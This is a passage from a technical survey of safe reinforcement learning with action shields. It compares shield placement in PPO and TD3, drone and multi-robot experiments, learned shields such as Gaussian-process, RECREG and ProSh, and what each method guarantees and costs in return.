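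Unlike A2C, PPO has a clip that limits changes in the proposals, including changes that never reach the motor. If the cart's mean moves from 1.5 to 2, the policy has shifted by one standard deviation, but more than 99 per cent of the time the cart executes 0.28 both before and after the shift. The clip also limits movement back toward the safe range, so a policy that has drifted far into the unsafe range needs many batches to return.

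TD3 differs because its policy is deterministic and follows the critic's slope. With the shield in the policy, the gradient includes the slope of the executed action with respect to the proposal. For the cart, this slope is 1 below the limit of 0.28 and 0 above it, so an unsafe proposal receives no correction from the task. With the shield in the environment, a perfect critic would also be flat above 0.28. But a neural network is rarely perfectly flat, and Markgraf and colleagues suggest that its errors can leave enough slope to keep the policy moving.

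When the shield is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't fix a zero gradient in the projection, so training needs other remedies. One is to add a loss on the squared distance between the proposed action and its projection. This loss accounts only for the current step, and it can move the policy to the boundary of the safe set but not into the interior. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that takes the proposed action before projection and estimates all future penalties, which can also move the policy into the interior.

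They tested these variants on four tasks, with seven training runs for each. The table shows average returns, where higher is better. Columns with a penalty or remedy show the best result from four weights, which slightly inflates their returns.

| Task | A2C | A2C, penalty | TD3, shield in environment | Same, penalty | TD3, shield in policy | Same, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177 | −25 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
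| Planar drone | −66 | −50 | −49 | −43 | −66 | −44 |
| Navigation | −19 | −22 | −34 | −33 | −51 | −26 |
| Building energy | −14.1 | −13.4 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

A2C on the pendulum shows how much harm aliasing can do. The shield still corrected 170 steps per episode after training without a penalty, but only about one with a penalty weight of 0.1. For TD3, putting the shield in the policy without a remedy did clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, and several of those runs never converged. With the better of the two remedies, the policy version matched or beat the environment version on all four tasks.

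Training with the shield in the loop took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The increase was smallest in the navigation task, where the shield only had to check whether a point lay in a given set, and largest for the drone and the building. Faster methods for differentiating through an optimiser may reduce it. Adding a penalty to the reward instead took no measurable extra time.

There is little reason to differentiate through the shield just to compute PPO's policy gradient, but a differentiable shield can also supply an additional loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines PPO with such a loss, whose gradient passes back through the shield and moves the policy towards proposing actions that need less correction. In the experiments with A2C, an extra loss on the mean did better than the reward penalty on the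 pendulum (−7 against −25) but worse on the drone (−59 against −50). An engineer might try the extra loss when the reward penalty fails or when they do not want to alter the reward.

### PPO on a simulated and a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on PPO. They simulated a Crazyflie drone, with twelve state variables and four thrust inputs, that had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The permitted region was 5 per cent smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving the region. The predictive filter had a horizon of 20 steps. The reward was at most 1 per step, for a maximum return of 250.

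The shielded versions in the table combine filtering, safe resets and the squared penalty. The comparison policies trained without a shield, one with a penalty of 0.1 for each violation. All results are averages over five training runs, tested from 100 starting states.

| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield | Rate of change of commands | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
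| Plain PPO | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| PPO, violation penalty | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Shielded, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| Shielded, w = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Shielded, w = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Shielded, w = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

Training with the shield raised the final return by about 7 per cent over plain PPO, but by only 2 per cent over PPO with a well-chosen violation penalty. The second difference is small relative to the standard deviations, which are around 14 points. Safety during training improved much more. The remaining 0.2 per cent of violations occurred because the filter used soft limits, which ensured that its optimiser always had a solution. No violations occurred in the tests with the filter on.

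With filtering and safe resets, PPO also needed only 40% as many interactions to reach a return of 200. But each training step took about five times as long, so the shielded learner needed roughly twice the computing time in this simulator. The tradeoff is worthwhile on a real machine, where interactions limit training more than computing time does.

Training with the shield in the loop is more practical when the shield takes less compute. Barrier functions are usually faster than predictive filters, and *FAITH* (2026) replaces the optimiser with a neural network that outputs the corrected action directly. At first the network barely changes the proposed actions, and training gradually gives more weight to safety. Errors in the network can still make its corrections unsafe.

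The rate-of-change column measures chattering. If a policy doesn't account for the shield, it keeps commanding actions toward a limit, the shield keeps correcting them, and the commands oscillate. Under backup replacement, for example, the cart's acceleration swung by 4 m/s² between steps. Such swings wear motors and brakes and waste energy. On the drone, shielded training with w = 1 halved the rate of change compared with plain PPO, and heavier penalties reduced it further. The violation penalty also reduced it a great deal, so flight can be made smoother without a shield during training.

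For the flights with a real Crazyflie, PPO trained in a simulator that included the drone's own software and randomly varied the drone's physical properties. Each policy made five flights, each consisting of a flat figure of eight flown twice in 15 seconds. Plain PPO scored 264 out of 375, PPO with a violation penalty scored 312, and shielded PPO with w = 1 scored 316. The policy with the violation penalty flew more smoothly than the shielded one, with a rate of change of 144 compared with 200.

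The shield reduced training violations from 48 per cent of steps for plain PPO to 6 per cent, but did not eliminate them. The largest recorded model error was 0.127, but the designers treated the extremes as outliers and set the filter's error bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. The flights are therefore stronger evidence for the training method than for a hard safety guarantee.

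### Dependence on the shield

A policy trained with a shield may never learn to be safe without it. The drone policy with w = 1 had the highest return of any shielded policy, but removing the shield cut its return from 214 to 31. With w = 0.1, the return fell to 11. These policies had never experienced the consequences of their unsafe proposals, and the penalty was too small to stop them from making such proposals. With w = 10, removing the shield did not change the average return, but the drone still broke its limits, as it did with every other policy in the test.

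The simplest option is to leave the shield on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adopts this as a principle and uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy can learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. If an engineer later replaces the shield with a more conservative one, the policy gets corrections it did not train with and may need further training.

Sometimes the shield is too slow or needs information that the deployed system won't have. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies teams of robots whose filter needs every robot's state and proposed action. For 20 robots, computing the joint correction took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the control period, while the policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. When the filter was switched off, policies that had been trained behind it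 with SAC collided in 98 per cent of episodes.

Their remedy trains the policy only on executed actions, using an off-policy method that never searches the critic for the best action, so an overestimated value cannot lead the policy to an unsafe action. Because the filter keeps near-collisions out of the data, the program also generates such states without a robot having to visit them, computes the action the filter would take in each, and trains the policy to imitate it.

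Without a filter, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes when their sensors covered only nearby objects. CBF-RL, a rival method that instead adds a barrier-based term to the reward, collided in up to 44 per cent of episodes in the same scenes. When the new policies received the whole scene as input, they collided in up to 8 per cent of episodes. The new policies also flew up to five real Crazyflies at once.

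Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small imitation errors do not accumulate if the policy sets the robots' velocities directly. If the policy breaks the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, the barrier value never falls below −ν/α. With ν = 0.1 and α = 2, a margin of 5 centimetres would absorb the error. But training measures the error only at sampled states, and the bound on collision probability assumes that these adequately cover the states the robots will meet. A shield that stays in place checks each state the robots reach.

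## What is guaranteed when the shield itself is learned

A sound shield remains sound when the policy is a neural network, because the induction proof for the cart makes no assumptions about the policy. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof.

The safety proof depends on how the shield judges proposed actions. If it uses a safety critic, a learned barrier function or a learned dynamics model, the proof must account for that component's errors. Designers accept this when they have no equations for the machine, or when it has too many state variables to compute a safe set exactly.

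### Why the worst error matters

The cart's exact safety value is V = 10 − p − v²/4, the distance from its resting point to the wall. Suppose a neural network V̂ approximates V and is never wrong by more than Δ in any state. The shield accepts a proposal if V̂ is at least Δ in the next state x′, and otherwise it brakes fully. After an accepted action,

V(x′) ≥ V̂(x′) − Δ ≥ 0

Full braking leaves V unchanged, so V stays at or above zero either way. A margin at least as large as the worst error therefore restores the hard guarantee.

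The margin also makes the shield more conservative. At p = 6 and v = 3, the exact shield accepts accelerations up to 0.28 m/s². With Δ = 0.1 metres, the learned shield is certain to accept them only up to 0.06 m/s², because the true value after an action must be at least 0.2 metres for the action to pass even when the network underestimates it by 0.1.

A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose the network is exact in 99 per cent of states and 1 metre too high in the rest. Its average error is 1 centimetre, well within a margin of 10 centimetres. But if the cart's next states are among the other 1 per cent, the shield accepts 1.2 m/s², the resting point moves to 10.89 metres, and the cart hits the wall at 1.9 m/s.

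Training the policy makes such mistakes more frequent. A policy rewarded for distance gets more reward wherever the shield lets the cart go too fast, so PPO reinforces the actions it proposes there. The shield's error rate on random states can therefore be far lower than its error rate under the trained policy.

Errors in a learned dynamics model also accumulate during lookahead. If each predicted step adds an error of at most d, and the machine multiplies existing deviations by L per step, the error after N steps is at most

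d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1))

With L = 1.1 and N = 100, the sum in brackets is about 138,000, so an error of a hundredth of a millimetre can grow to 1.4 metres. If the backup controller's feedback shrinks deviations by 10 per cent per step, the sum never exceeds 10. A backup controller that stabilises the machine can therefore matter more than a slightly better model.

### Gaussian processes as the safety model

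To choose a margin, the designer needs a bound on the error, which an ordinary neural network does not supply. A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a bell curve for each input instead of a single number. The curve is narrow near recorded data and wide far from it. Its variance at an input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here k(x, x) is the variance before any data, K holds the similarities between recorded inputs, the vector k holds the similarities between x and each recorded input, and s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. A common measure of similarity is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance in units of a fitted length scale. With a single recorded point and s = 0.1, the predicted standard deviation is 0.10 at that point, 0.80 one length scale away and 1.00 three length scales away.

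*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses these curves to extend model predictive shielding to machines with unknown dynamics. The designer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set that this controller never leaves. At each step, the shield does the following.

1. It starts from the measured state, with a spread equal to the sensor noise.
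2. It predicts the distribution of states after the proposed action, and then after each of up to N steps under the backup controller. It replaces each distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around each mean, wide enough to leave out only a small probability δₜ.
4. If every ellipsoid lies in the permitted region and the last lies in the invariant set, it executes the proposal. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

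A state that passes is recoverable with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Goodall and Belardinelli extend this guarantee to a whole run with a union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, even if the events depend on each other. A total risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps therefore allows 0.001 per cent per step. This avoids the problem with Koenighofer and colleagues' drone, whose policy could take a new 5 per cent risk at every step.

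If a run has no fixed end, the risk allowed at each step must shrink over time, for example as δₜ = 6δ/(π²(t + 1)²), which sums to δ over all steps. The first step then gets 61 per cent of the total risk and the thousandth only 0.00006 per cent, so the shield becomes steadily stricter.

### What the Gaussian-process proof assumes

The theorem behind this shield has four main conditions:

- The machine starts in the invariant set, and the backup controller keeps it there under every disturbance within known bounds.
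- The dynamics never change abruptly from one state to a neighbouring one, which excludes a bouncing ball.
- The Gaussian process is well calibrated. With a stated confidence, the true motion stays within a fixed multiple of the predicted spread at every predicted step.
- The true distributions are close enough to Gaussian that their skewness and heavy tails do not matter.

Computing the invariant set requires some knowledge of the dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli use the zonotope method of Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff, which needs equations of motion. The designer must therefore know how the machine behaves near its resting state, and the Gaussian process extends the permitted region outwards from there.

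The researchers tested the Gaussian assumption by drawing 5,000 samples from the fitted model at each predicted step. The distributions passed most of the tests for pole balancing. In the tasks with obstacles, they failed at every step from 12 to 20, the last step tested. The researchers consider the deviations mostly negligible and suggest that the approximate sampling may have caused some of them. But an event with a probability of 0.001 per cent would occur on average 0.05 times in 5,000 samples, so the samples reveal little about events that rare.

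Goodall and Belardinelli set the size of the ellipsoids using the one-dimensional bell curve, which gives 4.26 standard deviations for a risk of 0.001 per cent. In four dimensions, a Gaussian sample falls outside an ellipsoid of that size 0.11 per cent of the time, and reducing this to 0.001 per cent takes 5.34 standard deviations. The 0.001 per cent figure is correct for crossing one flat limit at one predicted step, but a machine usually has several limits, and the prediction covers many steps.

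### Results and computing times

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with several other methods on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table gives the average return and the share of safe runs at the end of training for five of the tasks. Model predictive shielding had the exact equations and faced no disturbances or sensor noise, so its task was easier. PPO with an adjustable penalty had neither a model nor a backup controller.

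| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Model predictive shielding | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200 / 100% | 200 / 100% | 188 / 91% |
| Same, while moving at a set speed | 31 / 100% | 43 / 100% | 171 / 81% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 91 / 100% | 85 / 100% | 73 / 88% |
| Passing an awkwardly placed obstacle | 23 / 100% | −2 / 100% | 34 / 0% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 / 100% | 1,000 / 100% | 624 / 0% |

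The Gaussian-process shield reached 100 per cent safety on all ten tasks, above the theoretical minimums of 90 to 99 per cent, which correspond to a risk of 0.01 per cent per step. However, violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated. The method also starts from a buffer of random experience, which must be collected without a working shield. The guarantee therefore covers the later part of training and the finished system.

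The hopping robot, with 11 state variables, shows how much the outcome depends on the backup controller. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot earned the full bonus for staying upright but never hopped. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the small invariant set. They also note that Gaussian processes become computationally demanding above about 20 state variables.

The policy was trained on short simulated runs inside the model, because the model's errors would have accumulated in long runs and could have destabilised training. For the same reason, A2C was chosen over PPO, which usually needs longer runs.

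An alternative to the Gaussian approximation is to sample many possible futures and check each one, but confirming that a risk is small takes many samples. For 99 per cent confidence that the risk is below 0.01 per cent, about 46,000 samples must all be safe, and for 0.001 per cent the number is about 460,000. Goodall and Belardinelli timed both approaches on the pole-balancing task, which has four state variables, using a model with 1,000 recorded points.

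| Steps ahead | Gaussian approximation | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s | 6.9 s |
| 20 | 1.7 s | 3.2 s | 35.6 s |
| 100 | 6.5 s | 15.2 s | 115.8 s |

The approximation is much faster at high levels of safety, but even five steps took longer than the cart's half-second interval. A real machine would need a faster implementation or much more time between decisions.

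### Shields that use a neural world model

A Gaussian process needs a short list of state variables, which a robot with only a camera does not have. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) instead uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how it will change. Before each action, the shield simulates many futures under the current policy. If too many of them break a safety rule within n steps, a backup policy takes over. The backup policy is also a neural network, trained to avoid violations.

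The theorem for this method gives the number m of simulated futures needed to estimate the risk to within e, with a chance of at most q that the estimate is further off:

m ≥ (2/e²) ln(2/q)

An error of 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence requires 4,239 sampled futures. The designer can easily increase the number of samples, but the theorem also requires an accurate model. In every state, the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the next state must be at most e²/(2n²).

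For Gaussian predictions with the correct spread, this condition allows the predicted mean to be off by at most e/n standard deviations. With e = 0.05 and n = 20 steps, that is 0.25% of a standard deviation, and the bound must hold in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition quite strong and suggest that meeting it in the states that matter for safety may be enough. Even then, the estimate determines only when the shield intervenes. The behaviour after an intervention is safe only if the backup policy has finished learning.

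In the experiments, training was far from meeting these conditions. On the easiest of three navigation tasks, versions of the method had between 9,000 and 14,000 violations in a million steps, compared with 25,000 for a world-model learner with an adjustable penalty but no shield. The shield also substantially reduced violations on the other two tasks, but a machine that must never collide would need a different method.

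### RECREG and its three modes

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) separates the proof from how the shield estimates risk. The method trains two policies, one for the task and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever failing. A failure counts as 1 whenever it happens, so late failures are not discounted. The shield accepts an action if taking it and then following the backup policy would lead to failure with probability below δₜ. A union bound again limits the total risk, and the proof works for any task policy.

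The backup policy only has to be safe enough from the starting states, not optimal, and the shield becomes more permissive as the backup policy improves. An older method, Recovery RL, instead estimates the risk under the combined behaviour of the task policy and the backup policy. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, this can make the shield block actions from which the backup policy could have recovered.

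RECREG has three modes, which differ in what the designer knows at the start.

In exact mode, the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A program computes the risk of every action in advance, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training. Measured safety exceeded the required level on three of four small test problems. On the fourth, it was 95.1 per cent against a required 96 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

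In model-based mode, the learner estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The guarantee then holds with high confidence once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. Up to a constant factor, the required number of visits is

(H/δ′)² |S| ln(|A||S|/q)

where H is the number of steps within which any danger shows itself, δ′ is a tolerance smaller than δₜ, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and q is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For the cart's coarse grid of 6,000 cells and five accelerations, with H = 10 and δ′ = q = 0.01, this comes to about 90 billion visits for each action in each cell. The formula is a worst-case bound, and learning may need far less data, but the proof does not cover a shield that starts with less.

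In model-free mode, the learner estimates the risk directly with updates similar to Q-learning. The estimates converge to the correct values under the usual conditions, including unlimited visits to every state and action, but this guarantee does not bound how long training takes before the shield is safe.

All three theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the effects of an unsafe action appear within a fixed number of steps. The cart meets the second condition because it hits the wall within a few seconds once it can no longer stop. For problems with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with a neural world model. They report few violations in a submarine video game, but the guarantee again depends on the world model being accurate enough.

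RECREG also addresses action aliasing when the learner uses a table. If the shield rejects a proposed action, the learner assigns that action a value of zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. The rejected action is therefore not credited with the return of the backup action that replaced it.

### ProSh and the limits of an expected cost

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also works without a model, but it bounds the expected cost instead of the probability of failure. The method adds a remaining risk budget to the state, and a safety critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the estimated cost of the policy's proposed action exceeds the budget, the shield mixes that action with the one that has the lowest estimated cost.

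Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1, and the critic estimates a cost of 0.3 for the preferred action and 0 for the safest action. Ignoring discounting, the shield executes the preferred action a third of the time, because a third of 0.3 is 0.1. A classical shield would always block the preferred action. Mixing the two actions can earn more reward, but it allows some crashes by design.

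For a starting budget x₀, the proof gives

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost can never exceed 1, so the bound is then useless. To keep the addition below 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 everywhere. Its average error on test data can't establish this, for the same reason as with the cart.

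Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as tabular Q-learning with sufficient exploration, or neural networks so large that training barely changes their weights. A designer using an ordinary network has to estimate Δ, and can use the formula to work out how much more accuracy is needed.

The proofs apply to finitely many states and actions. For continuous control, the team built a version on TD3 and tested it on six simulated tasks, with three training runs each. On the two tasks with a speed limit, the average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training. On two tasks that required circling inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after a short initial period. In the hardest task, where a car had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal, the cost exceeded the limit once the spread between runs was included. The limits were average costs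 of 5 or 10, so a result below the limit can still include many violations.

### Safety critics used as barrier functions

A critic can also replace a hand-derived barrier function. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, the critic h predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next 25 control steps (half a second). It is trained on recorded runs, with each state labelled by whether the robot fell within that time. Further training terms penalize drops in h along safe stretches that are faster than the barrier condition allows. Several critics are trained independently, and the shield averages the most pessimistic predictions.

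At run time, the shield approximates h by a straight line in the action, which turns the barrier condition into a single linear constraint gᵀu ≥ c. A formula then gives the corrected action without an optimiser:

u = a + g · max(0, c − gᵀa)/(‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

Here a is the proposed action, g is the gradient of the critic with respect to the action, σ is the disagreement between the critics, and λ is the penalty for violating the constraint. If the critics agree (σ = 0), the correction fully meets the constraint. If ‖g‖ = λ = σ = 1, it makes up only half the shortfall. The shield therefore corrects less where the critics disagree, although a proof would require a larger margin there. The pessimistic average only partly offsets this.

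In simulation, the robot fell less often than with plain PPO or with a shield that looked one step ahead. A critic with a horizon of 50 steps was harder to train and often did worse because it made the shield too conservative on unfamiliar terrain. The paper has no tests on a real robot and no theorem that rules out a fall.

Several steps would need proof before this critic could support a guarantee. The barrier condition holds only approximately, and only on the training data. The straight-line approximation is inaccurate for large corrections. The labels record whether one policy stayed upright, not whether a safe action will always exist. The horizon may also be too short: at 7.75 metres and 4 m/s the cart is certain to crash, but not within the next half second, so a critic with that horizon would learn to rate this state as safe.

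### Checking a learned barrier over the whole region

A designer can train a barrier function freely and prove afterwards that it is valid. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check two conditions for a neural network B. It must be negative in every failure state, and every state with B(x) ≥ 0 must satisfy

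max over actions a of [∇B(x) · (m(x) + b(x)a)] ≥ −α(B(x))

where m(x) + b(x)a gives the machine's motion, as in the section on correcting unsafe proposals.

The cart shows why testing sampled states is not enough. Suppose training produces B = 10 − p − 0.2v², which is correct for brakes that deliver 2.5 m/s². With the real brakes, B falls at 0.2v even under full braking, so with α(B) = 2B the condition fails wherever B is below 0.1v. For speeds up to 6 m/s, this band makes up 4 per cent of the states that the network marks as safe, so 96 per cent of random tests pass. But a policy that keeps pushing towards the wall drives the cart into the band, and if the cart enters it at more than 2 m/s, it can no longer stop in time.

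Earlier verifiers searched for such counterexamples with exact logical solvers or mixed-integer programs, which become very slow as the network grows. Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact search with bounds.

1. They divide the region into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. On each simplex, they pass linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and do the same for its gradient.
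3. They combine these with bounds on the machine's motion to get a linear lower bound on the condition.
4. If the bound shows that the condition holds throughout the simplex, that simplex is finished. Otherwise they divide it and try again.

The gradient is the harder part because it is a product of terms from different layers. A McCormick relaxation replaces each product with linear bounds. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 5, then xy ≥ 3x + y − 3. At x = 1.5 and y = 4, this gives 5.5, below the true value of 6. Smaller simplices make the bounds tighter, so a failed check may mean that the barrier is wrong or that the simplex is still too large.

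The method handles many kinds of neural networks, and a graphics card can process many simplices at once. In the experiments, it verified larger networks than the logical solvers could. The number of state variables still limits the method, because the number of simplices grows exponentially with it, as in a grid shield. Dividing only the simplices that fail reduces the work, but the growth remains exponential.

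A successful check gives a hard guarantee if the system follows the stated equations and the controller either reacts continuously or keeps an extra margin for the time between checks.

### Sampling and lookahead

If the region is too large to verify, the designer can test random states. If n independent samples all satisfy the condition, the designer can be 99 per cent confident that the condition fails in less than 4.6/n of the states, weighted by how often the test draws them. The faulty barrier above would almost certainly fail this test within a few hundred samples. The test could miss a much narrower band of failing states, and PPO might still drive the cart there.

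Testing the condition at regularly spaced states can prove that it holds everywhere, if the designer knows how quickly its value can change. For example, if the value changes by at most 10 per unit of distance and every state lies within 0.01 of a tested one, then a margin of 0.1 at the tested states is enough to ensure that the condition holds at all the others. With variables scaled to a range of 1, this takes 2,500 tests for two variables and 15.6 billion for six.

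The test data must also be new. Hashimoto and colleagues prove their confidence level for a set chosen before the data arrive. A program that searches for the largest set that passes on the same data tends to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance, so they call the result a candidate and require a separate argument to certify it. Their proof uses independent data for each step of the calculation. The same caution applies to a safety critic that keeps training while the machine runs, because a test of an earlier version of the network does not cover the current one.

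With a lookahead test, the safety proof does not depend on the learned critic, so errors in the critic can reduce performance but not safety. The critic may rank or suggest actions, but before executing one, the shield simulates that action followed by a trusted backup controller. When the faulty critic accepts 1.2 m/s², the simulated cart stops at 10.89 metres, so the shield rejects the action.

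This option requires a safety model with reliable bounds and a terminal set, which designers without equations lack. Where a model exists, the test can take milliseconds, whereas most checks with the Gaussian process took seconds.

### Methods and guarantees

| Method | What is learned | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy behind a sound shield | policy | safety model covers the real motion | the shield's own, unchanged |
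| Gaussian-process shield | dynamics | known backup controller and invariant set; calibrated, nearly Gaussian predictions | bounded risk over a run, with stated confidence, once calibrated |
| Approximate model-based shielding | dynamics and backup policy | very accurate model in every state; backup policy has converged | accurate estimate of the risk over the next n steps |
| RECREG, exact mode | task policy | finite states and actions; known transition probabilities | bounded total risk from the first step |
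| RECREG, model-based mode | transition probabilities and both policies | finite states and actions; enough visits to each pair | bounded total risk with high confidence, after those visits |
| RECREG, model-free mode | risk estimates and both policies | finite states and actions; unlimited visits | bounded total risk in the limit |
| ProSh | safety critic and both policies | finite states and actions; known worst error of the critic | expected cost at most x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ) |
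| Receding-horizon critic | safety critic and policy | training data resemble operation | none proven |
| Verified neural barrier | barrier function | correct equations; check succeeds everywhere; continuous control | hard |
| Learned critic with lookahead test | safety critic and policy | safety model covers the real motion; trusted backup controller and terminal set | hard |

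## What safety costs in performance

A learned shield needs a margin for its own errors, so it blocks some safe actions and may lower the return. Any shield also takes computing time and engineering work, and it can make training faster or slower.

### Where return is lost

A builder can locate a loss of return by comparing four numbers:

- the unrestricted optimum, the best return with no safety requirement
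- the safe optimum, the best return among policies that never fail
- the shielded optimum, the best return possible behind the shield in use
- the trained result, which the learner actually reaches behind that shield

Any safe controller has to give up the difference between the best return possible without safety constraints and the best return possible with them. A shielded controller can lose more return because its shield blocks some safe actions and because training is imperfect. In a simulator, the builder can estimate the best unconstrained return by training without a shield, and the best safe return by training behind a shield that uses the simulator's true parameters.

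The performance lost to a shield depends less on how many actions it blocks than on whether it blocks the best safe ones. Suppose the cart starts at p = 6 and v = 3 and earns reward for distance. Crashing earns 3.978, and the best safe run earns 3.961. A shield built for brakes of 1.6 m/s² lowers the largest safe acceleration from 0.28 to −0.30, but the best return is still 3.956, because the cart covers the same four metres slightly later. If the cart instead earned 10 points for stopping within 5 centimetres of the 10-metre line, a shield that kept it 10 centimetres away would make it lose all 10.

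### When a shield costs no return

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the safe and shielded optima are equal if the shield is perfect. A perfect shield turns a proposal a into an executed action φ(s, a) that meets two conditions in every state of the largest invariant safe set:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is safe.

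The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value. A controller that chooses only among safe actions u satisfies

V(s) = max over safe u of [r(s, u) + γ E V(s′)]

A learner behind the shield can propose anything, so its equation is

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The first condition ensures that the shield executes only safe actions. The second ensures that the learner can get any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions. For the cart at p = 6 and v = 3, proposals between −2 and 2 m/s² give executed actions between −2 and 0.28, exactly the safe range. Discounting guarantees that each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal.

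The comparison also includes every safe policy. If a policy could stay safe forever from a state outside the largest invariant safe set, adding the states it visits would make a larger invariant safe set, which is a contradiction.

### Testing the premises

An agent whose shield is based on a smaller invariant set can do no better than the best policy that stays inside that set. Oh and colleagues write that a "sufficiently permissive" shield does not reduce the return, but their theorem covers only perfect shields and does not bound the loss from a nearly perfect one. A shield can block some safe actions without reducing the return if it leaves a best safe action available in every state that the best policy visits, but designers rarely know beforehand which actions those are.

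The largest safe set must also contain at least one state. Its definition covers every possible disturbance, however unlikely. If gusts follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no upper limit, there may be no state from which safety is certain.

All training runs must start inside the set. Safe resets achieve this in a simulator, and a real machine can usually start at rest.

The theorem preserves any convergence guarantee the learner already had for fixed problems with bounded rewards, as long as the guarantee's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. This helps tabular Q-learning but not PPO or SAC with ordinary neural networks. The theorem also does not cover learning speed, and action aliasing can make the optimum hard to find without changing its value.

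The shield used in training must stay in place during operation, because the policy may depend on it. It must also respond the same way whenever the state and proposed action are the same. A shield that learns, or one that falls back on a stored plan, meets this condition only if its current bounds or plan are treated as part of the state.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car with two separately driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of benchmark tasks. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for approaching a fixed goal and must avoid four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving fast and close to the edge of a circle, and it must not cross the wall.

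The policy receives 72 measurements in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for an exact Hamilton-Jacobi solution. The researchers therefore trained a backup policy and a network that estimates the safety value, and used them in two shields. The value-based shield relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based shield uses model predictive shielding and gives the backup policy up to 100 simulated steps to bring the car almost to rest.

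The experiment compared SAC trained behind each shield with two unshielded learners. One was plain SAC, with each run ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which maximises return subject to a limit on expected cost. Each method had five random seeds and up to 100,000 steps in Goal or 150,000 in Circle.

| | Rollout-based shield | Value-based shield | Plain SAC | CPO |
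|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in Goal | none | some, but fewer than without a shield | second most | most |
| Violations in Circle | none | some, but fewer than without a shield | most | second most |
| Return in Goal | similar to plain SAC | similar to plain SAC | similar to the shielded versions | much lower |
| Return in Circle | highest | similar to plain SAC | similar to the value-based shield | almost none |

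The value-based shield had violations because its network gave wrong estimates for some states. The rollout-based shield used the same backup policy but confirmed each recovery in simulation. With more training, CPO matched the others in Goal. In Circle, it matched plain SAC but not the rollout-based shield.

These results show that practical shields can preserve return, but neither shield was perfect, so the experiments do not test the theorem's main premise. The task budgets and violation counts also exclude the 2 million steps used to train the backup policy. The comparison with CPO mixes the effects of the shield and the learner, because SAC reuses old data and its networks had 256 units per layer, compared with 64 for CPO. Plain SAC does not estimate the unrestricted optimum, because ending a run at a violation cuts off future reward and so encourages safety.

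### Faster or slower learning

In Circle, SAC learned much faster with the rollout-based shield than without it. Pursuing reward there means driving fast and close to the wall, so an unshielded learner spends many steps on runs that end in a crash. The gain was smaller in Goal, where the direct route is often clear.

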